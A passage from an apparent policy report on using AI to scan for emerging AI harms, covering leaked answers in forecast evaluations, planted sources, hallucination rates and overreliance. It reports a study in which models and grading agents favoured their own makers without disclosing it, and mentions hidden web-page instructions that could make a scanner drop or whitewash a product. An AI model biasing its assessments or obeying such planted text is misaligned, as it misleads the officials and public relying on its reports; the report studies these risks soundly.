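| Questions with at least one page giving a major clue from later | 71% | 81% |
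| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41% | 55% |

Some pages had old publication dates but contained newer information. A database of missile tests first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. One article from 2016 contained nothing newer itself, but a box of related stories beside it reported a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A timeline of US-Iran conflict that ran to 2025 revealed an answer because it mentioned no war.

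El Lahib and colleagues then gave a model different sets of pages for 93 questions. Its average Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages (0.244), but 0.108 with pages containing major clues. In this test, almost all of the apparent benefit of searching came from leaks. They had chosen questions where a page revealed the answer, so the effect of leaks across all questions would be smaller.

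Comparisons between models can also change when the test uses only questions resolved after every model's training data ended. In Douven's study, this restriction cut the most advanced models' apparent accuracy lead over small ones from 35.8% to 8.9%. Someone who chose a scanner based on the 35.8% figure might pay far too much for it.

El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a copy of the web saved before the outcome, but they didn't test this. It would stop pages from changing, although it wouldn't remove what the model learned in training. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains. If researchers write their questions from later news reports, a company that closed in 2024 will rarely appear in questions about 2025. Similarly, including a question about whether chatbots will worsen delusions suggests that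 somebody later thought they did.

Hindsight also biases people who grade old scans. But the text of the 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues has not changed, so news from 2025 could not have influenced it. An automated scanner can provide that kind of evidence only if its operators record its alerts now and compare them with later events.

### Late, missing and planted sources

Most automated scanners rely on news reports, so they detect most harms late and, like incident databases, miss those that victims keep private. Human scanners have the same problem, but they can also ask fraud investigators or psychiatrists what new harms they are seeing.

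Data from hospitals, insurers and complaint lines would fill some of the gaps. But privacy law limits what they can share, and someone has to decide in advance what to record. The ministry in the earlier example could count delusions that chatbots had endorsed only because someone scanning for risks had already thought of them.

AI-written articles make it harder to tell how many sources a claim has. Suppose one local website wrongly reports that an AI toy has injured a child, and 200 other sites use language models to rewrite the story. A scanner that counts articles will report a sudden rise in injuries. It could merge similar articles, but models often produce similar text even when they work separately, so it might also merge two genuine reports from different towns. Tracing each claim to its earliest source is safer but slow, and a rewritten article may not name its source.

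AI models' opinions can also end up in later models' training data. Kauk suspects that published surveys of experts shaped the models' estimates of existential risk. If news sites now report that AI systems put the risk at 10%, later models may train on those reports, and a future survey of models could show even closer agreement without any new evidence.

People with an interest in the result can manipulate an automated scan. A company facing complaints could publish hundreds of reassuring articles about its product, or a competitor could publish hundreds of alarming ones. A web page can also contain instructions to a language model in text that human visitors don't see. A scanner that followed them might leave the page out of its report or describe the product as safe.

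Restricting the scanner to approved sources would stop much of this, but it would also exclude the places where new harms first appear. In 2017, nobody would have approved an obscure Reddit forum as a source for government risk analysis. A reasonable compromise is to let the scanner read widely but require a person to open the original source before anyone acts on an alert. This again takes up reviewers' time, which is already the scarcest resource.

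### Confident guesses

Language models sometimes invent facts when they don't know the answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gives "hallucination rates" of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' page for the underlying test, lists a lowest rate of 4%, shared by two of Google's Gemini 4 models.

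The 59% doesn't mean that Astra gets most facts wrong. The calculation leaves out every question that the model answers correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

A model that answers 75% of questions correctly and 59% of the rest wrongly is wrong on about 15% of all questions. One that answers 40% correctly and 4% of the rest wrongly is wrong on 2.4%, but it leaves most questions without a full answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answers about 12% of questions wrongly. That is more than half of the questions it doesn't get right, so the model often guesses.

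The test measures what a model knows from training. A scanner usually has documents to work from, so its error rate should be lower. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' announcement of the original test, notes that web search can help, but that a model has to know what to search for. This is harder with emerging harms, because their names are new and few documents describe them. If a report about a chatbot incident doesn't give the victim's age or the software version, a model that tends to guess may make them up.

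Models can also misread a document that contains the right information. El Lahib and colleagues used a model to judge how much each web page revealed about the answer to a question. On 134 pages that people had also judged, the model chose the same category 76% of the time, and most of its errors were only one category away. That is accurate enough to estimate how often pages leak answers, but an official acting on a single alert would want greater accuracy.

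A scanning team can require an exact quotation for each claim and use an ordinary program to check that the words appear on the source page. This easily catches invented quotations, but not real quotations that the model has misunderstood or false statements on the page itself. Having a second model check the first will remove some errors, but the Colombian results suggest that both may misread the same passage in the same way.

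An analyst who can't find a date normally leaves it blank or asks a colleague, although human analysts also misread sources and some have made things up. A scanning team should therefore check a model's hallucination rate as well as its overall accuracy. The team may do better with a model that answers slightly fewer questions correctly but more often responds "I don't know" when it lacks the answer.

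### AI systems watching AI systems

Automated scanning for AI harms uses AI to investigate AI, a difficulty that doesn't arise when scanning for invasive mussels. The scanning tool's developer may also make the product that caused the harm.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour their own makers. The researchers asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst, while mentioning that the user might invest in a particular company. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, their maker, than when it was OpenAI. Claude's answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged its effect on the estimate. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slight bias against Google.

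In another test, closer to what a scanner does, they asked coding agents to grade written answers labelled as the work of different models, although one model had written them all. Anthropic's agent gave higher marks to answers labelled as Claude's than to those labelled as OpenAI's. OpenAI's agent did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. Asking the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's.

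The effects were often small. Betley and colleagues designed most of the tests by trying them on Claude first, so the results don't show which company's models are worst. They warn that even subtle favouritism would undermine the use of models to monitor other models.

A ministry could use the researchers' technique by giving its scanner the same incident report several times, changing only the company's name, and comparing the severity ratings. If a chatbot incident scores 7 out of 10 with one name and 5 with another, the scanner isn't fit to rank incidents by company. Removing the names is simpler, but a description of the product often reveals who made it.

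Changing the company's name would not reveal a bias in favour of AI in general. To check for one, the ministry could compare the ratings given to reports of bad advice from a chatbot with those given to otherwise identical reports about a human adviser, although the two cases may differ in ways that justify different ratings. Using a competitor's model would only partly solve the problem, because it might rate other companies' products too harshly, and models from different companies can share a bias.

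Human experts on AI also have conflicts of interest, and many work for the companies concerned. But they can declare a salary or shares, and a panel can exclude them. Betley and colleagues found that models mostly failed to disclose their biases, so a model's own declaration isn't reliable. For serious incidents, people without ties to the developer should read at least a sample of what the scanner dismissed.

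### Overreliance and warnings without an owner

When a scanning tool is usually right, its users tend to stop checking its output. An analyst who finds no mistakes in the first 200 summaries will probably read the next 200 less carefully, and may also stop looking for risks that the summaries leave out.

There is little direct evidence of how far this has gone among people who forecast or scan. Spiro looked for it by comparing the Metaculus community's forecasts on 179 questions before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but no more than would be expected if both were getting closer to the truth. This is weak reassurance, because the later forecasts date from soon after 1 February 2023, only two months after the launch, and the study had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured. Metaculus forecasters are also much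 more practised at questioning a probability than most officials are.

Reviewers could write down their own judgement before they see the tool's. A manager could also slip a few known harms and known false alarms into each month's batch and count how many the reviewers get right. Both methods take up some of the time that automation was meant to save, and reviewers may learn to recognise the test cases.

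Even a correct, carefully checked alert may achieve nothing. US agencies began advising families about cloned voices five years after researchers had warned of the danger, a delay in which language models played no part. Automation could make such delays more common, because an automated alert may have no expert who believes in it and can call a minister or write to a newspaper.

Several authorities also share responsibility for many AI products. If a scanner finds that children are telling an AI toy about abuse at home, the alert could concern the product safety regulator, the data protection authority, the education ministry or the police. If all four receive it, each may assume that another will deal with it. The government can avoid this by naming one office for each type of product before the scan begins and requiring that office to reply by a deadline.

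A deadline doesn't give the office any new powers. If the toy's maker is abroad and no law covers what the toy does with a child's secrets, the office may be able to do little more than warn parents. The duty to reply also has to be limited to a few alerts, because an office that must answer 1,000 a month will soon send everyone the same reply.
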